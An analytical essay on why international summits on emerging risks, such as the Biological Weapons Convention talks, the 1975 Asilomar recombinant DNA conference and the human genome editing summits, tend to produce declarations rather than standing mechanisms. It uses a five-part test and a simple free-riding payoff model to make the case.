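# Why international summits on emerging risks produce declarations instead of mechanisms

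## What counts as a declaration and what counts as a mechanism

An international summit is a short meeting at which heads of government, ministers or, more loosely, leading scientists try to agree on a position on a problem. Governments and researchers have often held summits when a new risk appeared. Molecular biologists met at Asilomar in California in 1975 to decide how to handle recombinant DNA, which is DNA spliced together from different organisms. Diplomats negotiated over the ozone layer in Vienna and Montreal in the 1980s. Leaders of the large economies met during the financial crisis of 2008. About fifty governments took part in four summits on nuclear security between 2010 and 2016, and a series of summits on artificial intelligence (AI) began at Bletchley Park in England in 2023.

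Most of these summits end with a text. A few also create a body that continues to work afterward, one that collects data, reviews what governments do, sets rules or funds something. To explain why most summits do not create such a body, we first need a way to distinguish the two results that does not depend on what the participants called them.

A declaration is a text in which summit participants state agreed views or intentions without giving anyone a continuing task. At meetings of the G7 (seven large industrial democracies) and the G20 (a wider group of major economies), it is usually a communiqué. A commitment is narrower, in that a named government or company promises to do a particular thing, whether or not anyone checks. In the Plaza Accord of 1985, for example, the finance ministers and central bank governors of five countries committed to act together to bring down the dollar. A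 mechanism is a standing arrangement in which someone has a mandate, resources and a recurring task.

In June 2026, *Non-legally binding international agreements* (Fife, 2026) presented a draft definition from a committee of the UN's International Law Commission. It covers written agreements between states or international organisations that create no rights or obligations under international law. The commission's rapporteur wanted the definition to include documents that contain commitments, but not every political text. This helps to separate commitments from declarations, but it leaves open whether anyone has a job to do afterwards.

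### The five-part test

Five questions settle that point.

1. Does a particular body have a mandate, meaning a task and the authority to carry it out?
2. Does it have staff and money?
3. Does the task recur, so that there is work next year as well?
4. Does information about what participants actually do reach someone who can compare it with what they promised?
5. Does anything happen to a participant that fails to perform?

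A mechanism must have a mandate, resources and a recurring task. It can have more or less information and stronger or weaker consequences, and these determine how much it can change anyone's behaviour.

In *Information and International Agreements*, Raustiala (2010) coded nearly 200 treaties by how they organise information, and treats missing information about performance as a frequent and major barrier to cooperation. Governments often leave this gap on purpose. They often choose soft law (agreed rules that are not legally binding) or omit monitoring and dispute settlement. The legal scholar Guzman finds this puzzling because states already have few means of enforcing promises against each other, and each of these choices makes their own promises less credible.

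Consequences are harder to observe, because governments can impose them even when the text doesn't mention them. *What's left out and why* uses a statistical model to predict which treaties should contain enforcement provisions. The interesting cases are the treaties that should have them but don't, some of which may rely on informal punishment. If a text specifies no consequences, researchers therefore need to look at what participants did to each other afterwards. They also need to look beyond the text for staff, who may work in national ministries rather than at a headquarters.

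The test must also specify what the mechanism is for, because a body can have a good mechanism for holding meetings but none for checking whether members keep their commitments.

### Binding law without a mechanism: the Biological Weapons Convention

*Form and Substance in International Agreements* (Raustiala 2005) distinguishes whether an agreement is legally binding from whether it comes with institutions that monitor and respond to non-compliance. The two vary independently, so a treaty is not necessarily a stronger agreement than a communiqué.

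The Biological Weapons Convention is the clearest example of law without much institutional machinery. It prohibits states from developing, producing or stockpiling biological and toxin weapons. It opened for signature in 1972, entered into force in 1975, and had 188 parties by February 2025. *The Next 50 Years* (2025), a briefing from the Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American non-profit, reports that the convention's Implementation Support Unit in Geneva had four staff and about $2.1 million a year. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which oversees the chemical weapons treaty, had a 2025 budget of roughly $94 million, some 45 times as much. In *The Biological Weapons Convention at 50* (2025), a collection from the UN's disarmament office (UNODA), the editors put the absence of a verification system first among the treaty's limitations.

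In the 1990s, governments began negotiating a legally binding protocol to add verification, but the United States broke off the talks in 2001, according to Arms Control Law's *Increasing assurance under the BTWC through biorisk management standards*. By then the piece's writer, who favoured verification, had concluded that the proposed tools dealt with past problems and not with the latest biology, so it is not clear that the protocol would have worked. Verification is also harder for biological weapons than for chemical or nuclear ones, because the same laboratories and equipment serve medicine and agriculture.

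The Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) is left with a small office whose income is uncertain. The BWC Implementation Support Unit (2009) reported three staff. By March 2017, unpaid dues had left only enough money to extend their successors' contracts to the end of April. Arms Control Law's *Pay up in the name of BW disarmament* (2017) reproduces the letter in which Russia, Britain and the United States asked the other parties to pay. The 2022 review conference added one post, but only until 2027, according to the United Nations' *Final Document of the Ninth Review Conference* (2022).

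On the five-part test, the unit has a mandate that governments must renew every few years, a handful of people, and recurring work. It services meetings, handles the reports that states file about their own activities, and writes an annual report. It counts as a mechanism for support but not for checking conduct, because nobody is assigned to verify the states' reports.

The treaty still has some value. NTI credits it with driving the dismantling of more than 20 offensive weapons programmes, and the BioWeapons Prevention Project's *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026), a set of daily reports from the negotiations in Geneva, says it played a major part in keeping such weapons from becoming widespread. Both judgements seem only partly plausible to us, because without inspections it is difficult to say how many programmes ended, or how many ended because of the treaty.

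Some bodies also do continuing work without a binding legal basis. The Financial Stability Board, which the G20 created in 2009, has staff and a full programme of work but no treaty behind it. The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, which sets standards for how much capital banks must hold, states that its conclusions were never intended to have "legal force" (quoted in Raustiala). The table lists these cases with two others.

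| | A mechanism for steering or checking conduct | No such mechanism |
|---|---|---|
| Legally binding | Chemical Weapons Convention: the OPCW has a technical secretariat and a network of designated laboratories | Biological Weapons Convention: 188 parties, four support staff, no verification |
| Not legally binding | Financial Stability Board; Basel Committee | Forest Principles, from the 1992 Earth Summit in Rio |

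UNODA reports that by the end of 2024 the OPCW had at least one designated laboratory in every region of the world. Nobody could report anything similar for biological weapons. The Forest Principles are at the other extreme. Their full title begins with the words "Non-Legally Binding Authoritative Statement of Principles", and summits most often produce texts of this kind. But a non-binding text can still lead to a permanent body. The Helsinki Final Act of 1975, which covered security and human rights in Europe, led in time to the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe, which still works through non-binding commitments.

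### How a summit text comes about

Leaders meet for only a day or two, so their personal representatives, called sherpas, negotiate the text over the preceding months. The host government circulates a draft, the other governments send amendments, and disputed words go into square brackets. The sherpas settle these one by one until only a few remain for the last night. *The Design of Informal Intergovernmental Organizations* points out that the G7 and G20 have no secretariat, staff or headquarters of their own. A different country leads their drafting each year.

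These sessions are closed, while the talks on strengthening the Biological Weapons Convention are more open. The diplomats in those talks work under a treaty, but the same rule applies to their drafting, and no text passes over an objection. The 2022 review conference failed to agree on a declaration but did set up the working group that holds the talks, giving it fifteen days a year and requiring it to decide by consensus. The group's August 2026 session shows the process in detail.

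The chair, the Brazilian ambassador Frederico Meyer, used a colour code. Green marked text that delegations had agreed in formal session, yellow marked text from informal talks, and brackets marked proposals still in dispute. Delegations were not committed even to the green text, because they had accepted it on the assumption that they would later accept the whole text. On the first morning, a delegation objected to the first yellow paragraph.

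Much of the discussion that followed was about wording and money. An earlier draft had the group "endorse" a set of biosecurity guidelines associated with the Chinese city of Tianjin. The draft under discussion said "acknowledge". Iran proposed "take note", the United States wanted the sentence removed, and China said it could go no further than "acknowledge". A fund for technical assistance was initially a charge on all members but, as India reminded the meeting, became voluntary in the search for consensus. Niger wanted experts to be selected "reflecting" fair geographical representation rather than "with due reflection of" it, because the second phrase expresses only a hope that the selection will be representative. According to the BioWeapons Prevention Project, the United States alone did not join the consensus on that passage.

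Amendments tend to move the text from "shall" towards "may consider" because a sentence that assigns a task burdens particular governments, such as the one that must pay or the one that must open its laboratories, and under consensus any of them can veto it. Recognising the importance of something burdens no one. The 2022 review conference, for example, wrote that it "decides to develop with a view to establishing a mechanism" for reviewing science. Nearly four years later, delegates were still negotiating who would sit on it.

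Funding pushes summits further toward declarations, since the diplomats who draft a text rarely control a budget. The BioWeapons Prevention Project (2025) reported an estimate of about $600,000 a year for a follow-on working group meeting twenty days a year, roughly 30 per cent of the Biological Weapons Convention's budget. Another of its reports gives estimates of two or three times that budget for the first phase of strengthening the convention, at a time when many governments allow no growth in their contributions to international bodies. These sums are small for any large state, but a finance ministry still has to approve them.

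A host's deadline can weaken an agreement or help negotiators reach one. A host that has invited the world's press needs a text on the closing day, and the quickest way to get one is to delete the disputed sentence. But negotiators also hold back their last concessions until time is nearly gone, and a deadline forces them to make those concessions. The BioWeapons Prevention Project has seen deadlines do both. The Biological Weapons Convention's working group begins its final five days on 7 December 2026, ahead of a review conference in 2027. NTI's *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026) notes real movement on the science body and deep disagreement over export controls. Consensus also lets a single government stall a treaty's routine business. Russian objections to how observers take part have reduced the convention's annual meetings since 2022 to bare formalities,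 according to the BioWeapons Prevention Project (2025).

### Why governments choose informal texts

Drafting habits explain part of the outcome, but governments also have reasons to want an informal text from the start. It is quick, because nobody has to draft final clauses or wait for parliaments to approve it. It can also be kept secret. The United States and the Soviet Union ended the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 by informal agreement, and the American promise to withdraw missiles from Turkey stayed secret for years. Governments can revise an informal text at the next meeting, and they can drop it without giving notice or breaking the law, which matters most when nobody yet knows how large a risk is or what controlling it will cost.

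The United States has a strong motive to avoid ratification, because a treaty needs the votes of two thirds of the Senate. *The Rise of Nonbinding International Agreements* (Bradley, Goldsmith and Hathaway, 2023) describes a treaty process that has been declining for decades, with non-binding agreements increasingly overshadowing both treaties and the executive agreements that had partly replaced them. The databases built for the study contain more than 3,000 American non-binding agreements.

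Vabulas and Snidal (2013), in *Organization without delegation*, showed that many intergovernmental bodies, including the G7 and G20, lack a treaty, a permanent secretariat, or both. Vabulas and Snidal (2020) add that such bodies appeal to governments because they can organise themselves without giving up autonomy to an outside body. Manulak and Snidal, in *The Supply of Informal International Governance*, count an increase in informal bodies from 27 to more than 140 after 1990, while formal ones increased only from 320 to 340.

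*Soft Pooling* (Abbott and Biersteker, 2024) distinguishes between pooling authority, where states decide something together, and delegating it, where they authorise an international body to act. The G-groups pool without delegating. A G20 summit can therefore reach a real joint decision that nobody has instructions to carry out, unless the leaders also assign it to someone.

Formal law keeps some advantages. Abbott and Snidal (2000), in *Hard and Soft Law in International Governance*, describe the benefits of "hard" law, meaning precise and binding obligations that a third party can interpret and apply, and explain why governments and firms often prefer something softer. Hathaway, in *Nonbinding International Agreements*, lists reasons for negotiators to want a binding text even where no court will ever enforce it: breaking it damages a government's reputation, domestic courts may take it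 up, and signing it signals that the government is serious. Governments sign informal agreements because they are easy to leave, and others discount the signatures for the same reason.

Scholars disagree about how far governments choose the form to fit the problem. Roger (2016), in *Preferences Power and the Emergence of Informal Intergovernmental Organizations*, gives more weight to domestic constraints and the power of the states involved, arguing that the literature relies too heavily on this functional account. A host who chooses a better-defined problem is more likely to change the outcome if the form follows from the problem than if it follows from the domestic politics of a few powerful states.

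### Ten states and a shared danger

A small calculation shows why the wording of a text may matter less than what surrounds it. Suppose ten states face a common danger. A state that acts against it loses 10 units, and each of the ten, itself included, gains 3. The numbers are illustrative, but economists use games like this to study environmental treaties.

If *k* other states act, a state that also acts receives 3(*k* + 1) − 10, or 3*k* − 7, while a state that does nothing receives 3*k*. Doing nothing is therefore better by 7, whatever the others do. A state that acts alone gets −7 instead of 0, and a state that drops out while the other nine act gets 27 instead of 20. A government that considers only its own payoff stays out and hopes the rest will act, even though each state would get 20 if all ten acted and 0 if none did. This is called free riding, which means benefiting from others'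 restraint without exercising any.

If all ten leaders sign a declaration that every state should act, none of these payoffs change. A state that signs and does nothing still gets 7 more than it would if it signed and acted.

Suppose instead that participants can penalize outsiders, for example by restricting trade with them, so that an outsider loses 1 for each participant. An outsider facing *k* participants now receives 3*k* − *k*, or 2*k*.

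| Other states taking part | Payoff from joining | Payoff from staying out, no penalty | Payoff from staying out, with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −7 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 5 | 12 | 8 |
| 7 | 14 | 21 | 14 |
| 8 | 17 | 24 | 16 |
| 9 | 20 | 27 | 18 |

With seven others inside, a state is indifferent between joining and staying out. With eight, it does better to join, because the penalty for staying out has grown to 8, which exceeds the net cost of 7 for acting. With fewer than seven, the agreement unravels, which is why a treaty's starting rule can matter so much. If obligations begin only once nine states have ratified, a government risks nothing by ratifying early, since it need not act until the others are bound too. The ninth state to ratify raises its payoff from 0 to 17. The tenth gets 20 by joining and 18 by staying out. A member that left a nine-state agreement would drop from 17 to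 16, so the agreement sustains itself.

The example is heavily simplified. Trade restrictions also hurt the states that impose them, so the threat works only if those states would really carry it out. States differ in size and in what they stand to lose. Governments also meet again, and the prospect of losing future cooperation can partly replace a penalty. If every state stops acting for good as soon as one defects, a defector gains 27 once and nothing afterwards, against 20 in every year of cooperation. Cooperation is then the better choice for any state that values next year's payoff at more than about 26 per cent of this year's (7 divided by 27), which requires little patience. It is harder to ensure that somebody notices the defection, which takes information and usually staff, and that the other nine states are willing to give up 20 each to punish it.

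A declaration can play one role in this arithmetic, which is to convince states that others will join. With the penalty in force, everybody staying out and everybody joining are both stable outcomes, and each state will join only if it expects at least eight others to do so. A meeting at which ten leaders publicly say they intend to ratify can create that expectation. This can work because an agreement already contains the penalty and the starting rule, so joining is in each state's interest once enough others have joined.

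## The Asilomar conference on recombinant DNA, 1975

The Asilomar conference ended on 27 February 1975, a month before the Biological Weapons Convention came into force. *Two golden anniversaries in the biological sciences* (Imperiale and Casadevall, 2025) points out that states made the treaty, while individual scientists organised the conference. The scientists had no power to bind anyone, yet sixteen months later the United States had detailed safety rules for recombinant DNA, a committee to revise them and a procedure for checking laboratories.

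### From a pause to a set of rules

In a recombinant DNA experiment, researchers join DNA from one organism to a carrier, called a vector, that can copy itself inside a host cell. The vector is usually a virus or a plasmid, a small ring of DNA found in bacteria. In the 1970s, researchers favoured *Escherichia coli* as the host. Some strains of this bacterium live in the human gut, so biologists feared that an altered strain might escape and pass on its new genes.

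Yi (2025), in *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate*, traces the fear to an experiment planned by Janet Mertz, a graduate student in Paul Berg's laboratory at Stanford University. Her plans led to an earlier Asilomar conference in 1973. That summer, participants at another meeting asked the US National Academy of Sciences to study the hazards, and the Academy asked Berg for help.

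In July 1974, Berg's committee of eleven published a letter, *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore et al., 1974), asking scientists everywhere to join them in putting off two types of experiment. One would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins. The other would link DNA from animal viruses, including cancer viruses, to DNA that copies itself in bacteria. The letter also urged caution in splicing other animal DNA into bacteria.

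It then asked the director of the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main federal funder of American biomedical research, to consider setting up a committee to assess the hazards and write guidelines. Its last request was for an international meeting early the following year. NIH created the committee on 7 October 1974, more than four months before the meeting.

Many scientists protested against the pause, but according to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*, everyone observed it. Some Europeans suspected a trick. *Asilomar Across the Atlantic* (Cassata and de Chadarevian, 2025) quotes the Zürich biologist Charles Weissmann on a rumour that the Americans had collected the first interesting results and now wanted to keep everyone else out.

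About 150 people came to Asilomar. NIH's *Recombinant DNA Research Guidelines Draft Environmental Impact Statement* (1976) counts 52 foreign scientists from 15 countries, 16 members of the press and four lawyers. The participants had to decide whether to end the pause and, if so, under what conditions. Some saw no need for conditions, and James Watson, co-discoverer of the structure of DNA, heckled, saying nobody could even measure the risks. The participants voted on a provisional statement, which the organisers then redrafted to reflect the votes.

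The NIH committee held its first meeting in San Francisco immediately after the conference. It proposed that NIH use the Asilomar recommendations until the committee could write more specific ones, and NIH agreed. The committee's first full draft, in July 1975, drew many critical letters, mostly from people who thought it was too lax. In December the members compared three versions line by line and voted on each item. NIH held a public meeting in February 1976, sent some of the objections back to the committee, and issued its Guidelines on 23 June.

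### Matching containment to risk

*Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1975) rests on two principles. Researchers should build containment into the design of an experiment, and the strength of the containment should match the estimated risk. Since nobody could estimate the risks well, researchers were to start with strict precautions and adjust them with experience.

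The statement described four levels of containment: minimal, low, moderate and high. At the minimal level, workers wore laboratory coats and did not eat, drink or smoke at the bench. A high-risk laboratory had air locks, lower air pressure than its surroundings, and showers for everyone leaving. Biologists also realised that they could create a biological barrier by breeding weakened bacteria and vectors that would be very unlikely to survive outside a laboratory, so that an escape would matter much less. The organisers counted this barrier among the meeting's main achievements.

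DNA from birds and mammals might contain hidden viruses able to infect people, so the conference statement called for cloning it in a weakened host in a moderate-risk laboratory. It advised against some work altogether for the time being, such as cloning DNA from highly dangerous microbes.

NIH turned this outline into Guidelines that laboratories could follow, with four levels of physical containment (P1 to P4) and three levels of biological containment for *E. coli* (EK1 to EK3). Each permitted experiment required one physical level and one biological level. The table, based on Singer (1977), *A Summary of the National Institutes of Health (USA) Guidelines*, gives the requirements for some "shotgun" experiments, in which a researcher clones a mixture of fragments from an organism's whole DNA. It omits special cases such as embryonic tissue and species that produce toxins.

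| Source of the DNA | Physical level | Biological level |
|---|---|---|
| Primates | P3, or P4 | EK3 with P3, or EK2 with P4 |
| Birds | P3 | EK2 |
| Cold-blooded vertebrates | P2 | EK2 |
| Plants | P2 | EK1 |

A researcher working with bird DNA thus needed a P3 laboratory and an EK2 host. Either requirement could be lowered by one step if the researcher first purified a single fragment to 99 per cent and showed that it carried no harmful genes. As of January 1977, work with primate DNA could go ahead only in one of the few P4 laboratories, because nobody had submitted an EK3 system for approval. NIH (1976) acknowledged that the Asilomar recommendations would have allowed research under less strict conditions. Turning the Asilomar statement into rules made it stricter, whereas diplomatic negotiation usually weakens a draft.

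### How NIH made the rules count

NIH applied the Guidelines through its ordinary grant process. Applicants had to estimate the hazards of an experiment, describe the containment they would use, and certify that they had suitable facilities and trained staff. Their university or institute had to set up a biohazard committee that could inspect the laboratory and confirm that it met the standard. NIH's scientific reviewers then considered the safety plan along with the science. If the reviewers and the applicant could not agree, the case went to the NIH committee or to a new office for recombinant DNA.

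All five parts of the test for a mechanism were therefore present in some form. The committee had a mandate and NIH staff, and it had to review the rules at least once a year. Information about laboratories reached people who could compare it with a written standard, and a researcher who ignored the rules risked losing a grant. The Congressional Research Service (1982) noted that the Guidelines were not law, but that an agency could enforce them on anyone receiving its funds.

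A grant condition also changed the incentives. During the pause, a laboratory that quietly went ahead would have gained a lead over its rivals and risked only its colleagues' disapproval. After June 1976, it could also lose its funding. NIH sent the Guidelines to about 25,000 grantees and contractors. By January 1977, the National Science Foundation, the Department of Defense and two other federal agencies had said the rules would apply to their grantees too.

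The checks had weaknesses. The scientist who ran the experiment kept the main responsibility. The local committee belonged to an institution that wanted the grant, and NIH was promoting the same research it restricted. These weaknesses did not make the checks worthless, but an outside inspector would have been a stronger check.

Another explanation of why the conference led to rules concerns its language. Making Science Public's *Asilomar 1975 and 2025* (2026) applies speech act theory, the study of what people do by saying things. On this account, the scientists of 1975 bound themselves to a course of action, and NIH could take up that promise and make it official. This fits the 1974 letter, whose signatories themselves gave up experiments. It fits the 1975 statement less well, since much of that text is advice, including that scientists use its proposals only until national bodies have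 written their own codes.

The statement's precision and its recipient seem to us to explain more. It listed types of experiment and the equipment each required, and it went to a committee that already had the task of writing such rules. Without that committee, the same text might have remained a respected set of recommendations. The organisers deserve some credit, because they had asked for the committee and the meeting in the same letter.

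The participants also accepted reform because they expected federal regulation to be harsher, according to Cobb (2025) in *If Anything Can Happen, It Certainly Will*. For most of them, an NIH rule that scientists had helped write was the better of the two likely outcomes.

### What the agenda left out

The organisers got agreement in four days partly by confining the meeting to the safety of experiments. They excluded biological weapons and the ethics of altering genes, including human ones. Weapons seemed settled because states had already signed the Biological Weapons Convention, according to Rice University's *Biotechnology governance entreaties released, echoing legacy of 1975 recombinant DNA guidelines*.

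That confidence was misplaced, because the Soviet Union had recently begun a large secret weapons programme. Cobb reports that members of the friendly Soviet delegation at Asilomar were involved in it. A debate probably would not have exposed the programme, but it might have left the participants less sure that the treaty had dealt with the problem.

The conference also did not discuss money. A few weeks before it met, Berg learned to his horror that Stanford and the University of California, San Francisco had secretly moved to patent a key technique. Cobb thinks that if this had come out in time, the scientists' effort to regulate themselves would have looked like a way of getting rich.

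Critics mainly object that a small group chose which questions counted. GMWatch (2025), a site critical of genetic engineering, quotes the historian Charles Weiner as saying that the conference dealt with "the means, not the ends". Senator Edward Kennedy objected at the time that the scientists were making public policy in private. *CRISPR Democracy*, an essay in *Issues in Science and Technology* that opposes using Asilomar as a model for gene editing, argues that scientists reduced the matter to the risks they knew best and then expected everyone else to defer to them. It interprets the later fights over genetically modified crops, with their boycotts, import restrictions and wrecked research plots, as the public reopening questions that Asilomar had closed.

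Hurlbut (2025) argues in *Taking responsibility* that the conference's legacy is a style of self-regulation that may protect scientists' autonomy in the short run but eventually breeds distrust.

The conference's defenders have a good reply to part of this criticism. Berg argued in 2008 that the conference had let geneticists pursue their research without endangering public health. Genetic Literacy Project's *The Asilomar conference and its lessons for the regulation of gene-editing* (2015) reprints an account by a non-scientist who attended in 1975 and brought many of the leaders back 25 years later. The consensus at the reunion was that the first meeting had succeeded only because its organisers limited it to safety. But the writer thought that a group dominated by scientists would be too self-interested to settle the wider questions that gene editing raises.

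The process also became more open after the conference. NIH announced its committee's meetings in advance, let the press attend, and asked advisers on law, ethics, consumer affairs and the environment to review the draft. A few public representatives later joined the committee, but critics regard them as tokens. Britain went further and gave laboratory employees and the public seats on its national advisory group.

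Some of the criticism goes too far. *CRISPR Democracy* claims that the conference never discussed the difference between laboratory and industrial scale, but the summary statement warns of serious problems in large-scale use and advises against some experiments of more than 10 litres. The NIH Guidelines also barred the deliberate release of altered organisms, at least temporarily. The link to the crop disputes is also hard to prove, because they were fiercest outside the United States, where the conference had less influence over policy, although people who had no voice at Asilomar might have trusted the result less for that reason.

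We think it was reasonable for the organisers to narrow the agenda to get a safety rule in 1975. It was a mistake to treat that rule afterwards as an answer to the questions they had set aside.

### Industry, other countries and looser rules

The Guidelines were a condition of NIH grants, so a company that paid for its own research had no obligation to follow them. Firms such as Merck and Searle knew the recommendations because they had sent scientists to Asilomar, but NIH lacked the leverage over them that it had over universities. In 1977 Singer expected extensive voluntary compliance from the private sector, while officials looked for a way to extend the requirements to it.

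It also could not bind other countries. Britain had appointed its own expert group within days of the 1974 letter and had a separate code by the summer of 1976. The British approach relied more than the American one on a national board that judged experiments case by case, and it prohibited no experiments outright. Elsewhere in Western Europe, many governments looked for guidance to the European Molecular Biology Organization, a private association of leading biologists. Its advisory committee first recommended the American rules and later let each country choose between the British and American codes.

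EMBO's committee also opposed stricter rules. At its first meeting, in February 1976, it called the forthcoming NIH Guidelines the upper limit of what was necessary, given the scant evidence of danger. Over the next four years, as Cassata and de Chadarevian describe, it pressed for lower containment levels in both Europe and the United States. France approved an experiment with DNA from an adenovirus, a common virus, in a P3 laboratory when the United States would have required the stricter P4. At NIH hearings in December 1977, EMBO's representative called the American rules too strict, and the *New York Times* reported that Europeans were already doing work still barred in the United States.

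A month later, American and European virologists met at Ascot in England and concluded that cloning viral DNA was no more dangerous than handling the virus itself. NIH adopted most of their recommendations in December 1978. In its revised text, NIH also suggested that anyone who wanted special precautions should have to justify them.

Supporters can fairly describe this as a rule responding to evidence, as the Asilomar statement had asked. By 1977 biologists broadly agreed that the laboratory strain of *E. coli* was safe. EMBO also sponsored a direct test, in which researchers put DNA from polyoma, a mouse virus, into recombinant molecules and measured how well these infected mouse cells. None was as infective as the virus's own DNA. But EMBO's committee discussed those results only in February 1980, more than a year after NIH had relaxed its rules, so the test cannot have been the main reason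 for the change. Expert judgement and the fear of falling behind explain much of it. Strict rules slowed each country's research, so one country with looser rules was enough to make the others reconsider theirs.

While EMBO's committee pressed for looser rules, the European Molecular Biology Laboratory in Heidelberg was building a high-containment facility for recombinant DNA research. The relaxed rules soon made the facility obsolete.

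### The committee after the emergency

As fears about laboratory bacteria faded, the NIH committee had less to do in its original field and moved on to others, starting with the release of altered organisms outdoors. Morgan's *Biotech Panel Wrestles With Oversight Role* describes a panel whose charter no longer fitted the technology, while other federal agencies were moving to regulate the same experiments. Later the committee reviewed proposals for gene therapy, which introduces genes into patients to treat disease.

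That role brought the committee into competition with the Food and Drug Administration, which already had legal authority over such trials. NIH's *Recombinant DNA Research* (1996) states that NIH proposed abolishing the committee in July 1996. NIH (1997) reports 71 written comments from companies, patients' groups, scientists and others. The committee survived, but in 1997 it lost its say in approving individual trials and was left mainly to discuss new kinds of proposal in public.

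The Recombinant DNA Advisory Committee cost NIH little to run. Its charter (NIH, 2005) estimates two person-years of staff support at $245,676 a year. That figure excludes the far larger effort of the local committees, which universities paid for. Under the charter, the committee would expire in 2007 unless NIH renewed it. In 2019 NIH ended the review of individual gene therapy trials and replaced the committee with one that advises on emerging biotechnology in general.

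The central committee shrank and disappeared, but the local committees and the Guidelines remained in place. Rice University credits the 1975 statement with influencing the biosafety levels that laboratories around the world still use. A mechanism may be easier to create if governments can wind it down when the risk turns out smaller than they feared.

### The anniversary meeting of 2025

In February 2025 about 300 people met at Asilomar to discuss the future of biotechnology. The organisers invited people the 1975 meeting had left out, including social scientists, Indigenous groups, activists, and researchers from China and the Global South. Participants worked on five themes: pathogens and weapons, AI in biotechnology, synthetic cells, the release of organisms into the environment, and the public's role in all four. They did not debate human genetic engineering, which a separate series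 of summits had taken up.

The meeting reached no single conclusion on its subject or on whether to repeat the 1975 model. Over the following three months, groups of participants wrote 27 documents called "entreaties", a word chosen so that people could support one without accepting every detail. An entreaty needed the backing of only 10 per cent of attendees to be published.

The microbiologist Michael Imperiale, a participant, told Michigan Public (2025) that so few people did this kind of research in 1975 that it could be kept more or less under control. The tools are now cheap and widespread, and Imperiale found it hard to imagine such a meeting happening again. Cobb, who also took part, argues that the first conference had one limited aim that a vote could settle, while the second was far more ambitious and inevitably fell short of its aims. Cobb does not consider this a failure, because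 the second conference's entreaties were meant to start arguments.

Making Science Public is more critical. It welcomes the openness about disagreement but objects that nobody who signed an entreaty promised to do anything, which leaves a regulator with nothing to adopt. The point about regulators is too strong as a general rule, since they can adopt good advice from people who have promised nothing. Some of the entreaties, such as the one on assessing the risks of environmental release, are detailed enough to be a starting point. But there was no equivalent of the 1974 NIH committee, with a budget that researchers depended on, to turn them into rules.

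Wider participation did not settle whether the meeting was legitimate either. GMWatch's *Civil society groups warn new Asilomar conference* (2025) reports an open statement, published during the meeting, that challenged its democratic standing and insisted that scientists must not regulate themselves. Some of the discussion may still reach governments through a workshop that the Hoover Institution held straight afterwards, which was meant to inform recommendations that the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, was preparing for its members.

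## The human genome editing summits, 2015 to 2023

Scientists and policymakers held summits on human genome editing in Washington in 2015, Hong Kong in 2018 and London in 2023. The most disputed subject was heritable editing, which means changing the DNA of eggs, sperm or embryos and using them to start a pregnancy. The resulting child can pass the change to later generations. Somatic editing alters other cells, such as the blood cells of someone with sickle cell disease, and affects only that patient.

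National academies, learned societies that elect prominent researchers and advise governments, convened all three summits. David Baltimore chaired the Washington summit's twelve-member organising committee, which included Paul Berg. Both had helped to lead the 1975 Asilomar meeting on recombinant DNA. Participants at Asilomar had voted on a draft, whereas the organising committee of each genome editing summit issued the closing statement as its own conclusions.

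### How the wording moved

| Summit | Conveners | On heritable editing | What the committee asked for next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Washington, December 2015 | US National Academies of Sciences and of Medicine, Royal Society, Chinese Academy of Sciences | "irresponsible to proceed" without proof of safety and "broad societal consensus" | A permanent international forum |
| Hong Kong, November 2018 | The two US academies, Royal Society, Academy of Sciences of Hong Kong | "remains irresponsible at this time", but time to define a "translational pathway" | A forum, an international registry of experiments, more summits |
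| London, March 2023 | The two US academies, Royal Society, UK Academy of Medical Sciences, World Academy of Sciences | "remains unacceptable at this time" | Continued dialogue and collaboration |

In *On Human Gene Editing* (National Academies, 2015), the Washington summit's committee supported laboratory research on embryos. It opposed using any edited embryo to start a pregnancy until researchers had resolved the questions of safety and effectiveness and society broadly agreed that the proposed use was appropriate. The committee named nobody to decide when either condition was met. It did ask the host academies to create a forum that would write guidelines and help countries coordinate. The academies' presidents welcomed the call, according to the Royal Society's *International Gene Editing Summit* (2015), but three years later the Hong Kong committee was still asking for a forum.

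By then much of the expert discussion had moved from whether to allow heritable editing to how. A 2017 report from the US academies concluded that trials might be permissible under ten criteria, and *Initial heritable genome editing* describes the academies as the first renowned institution to openly embrace a future clinical use. The Hong Kong committee took a similar position in the National Academies' *Statement by the Organizing Committee of the Second International Summit* (2018). It still opposed any trial, but it wanted someone to define the laboratory evidence, professional standards and checks on practitioners' competence that would be required before one. It no longer mentioned broad societal consensus, and its criteria instead included "attention to societal effects", which is much easier to satisfy.

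In the Royal Society's *Statement from the Organising Committee of the Third International Summit* (2023), the London committee dropped the pathway called for in 2018 and treated whether anyone should use heritable editing as an open question. It focused largely on somatic treatments, whose cost it called unsustainable. Its request for further work was also the weakest of the three summits', because it asked for dialogue, which requires no new body.

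### A birth on the eve of the second summit

On 25 November 2018, two days before the Hong Kong meeting opened, news media reported that one of its scheduled speakers, He Jiankui of the Southern University of Science and Technology in Shenzhen, had produced edited babies. He Jiankui had tried to disable CCR5, a gene involved in HIV infection, in human embryos, and twin girls had been born. The organisers had invited him because of his earlier work and did not know about the pregnancy, according to the National Academies' *Second International Summit on Human Genome Editing* (2019).

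The committee's first response shows how limited its options were. The day before the summit, it issued the National Academies' *Statement from the Organizing Committee on Reported Human Embryo Genome Editing* (2018), which listed the existing guidance and said that whether the work conformed to it "remains to be determined". The committee then moved He Jiankui's talk to a separate slot. More than 500 people attended the summit and some 80,000 watched the webcast, so the questioning was at least very public. Participants objected to the secrecy, the parents' inadequate consent, and the use of editing when there were other ways to prevent HIV infection. Baltimore called the episode "a failure of self-regulation by the scientific community".

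In its closing statement two days after that first response, the committee condemned the procedure as irresponsible and asked for an independent assessment of the claims. It could do little more, because it had no authority to inspect a hospital or demand records. It also had no power over the second pregnancy that He Jiankui had announced to the audience.

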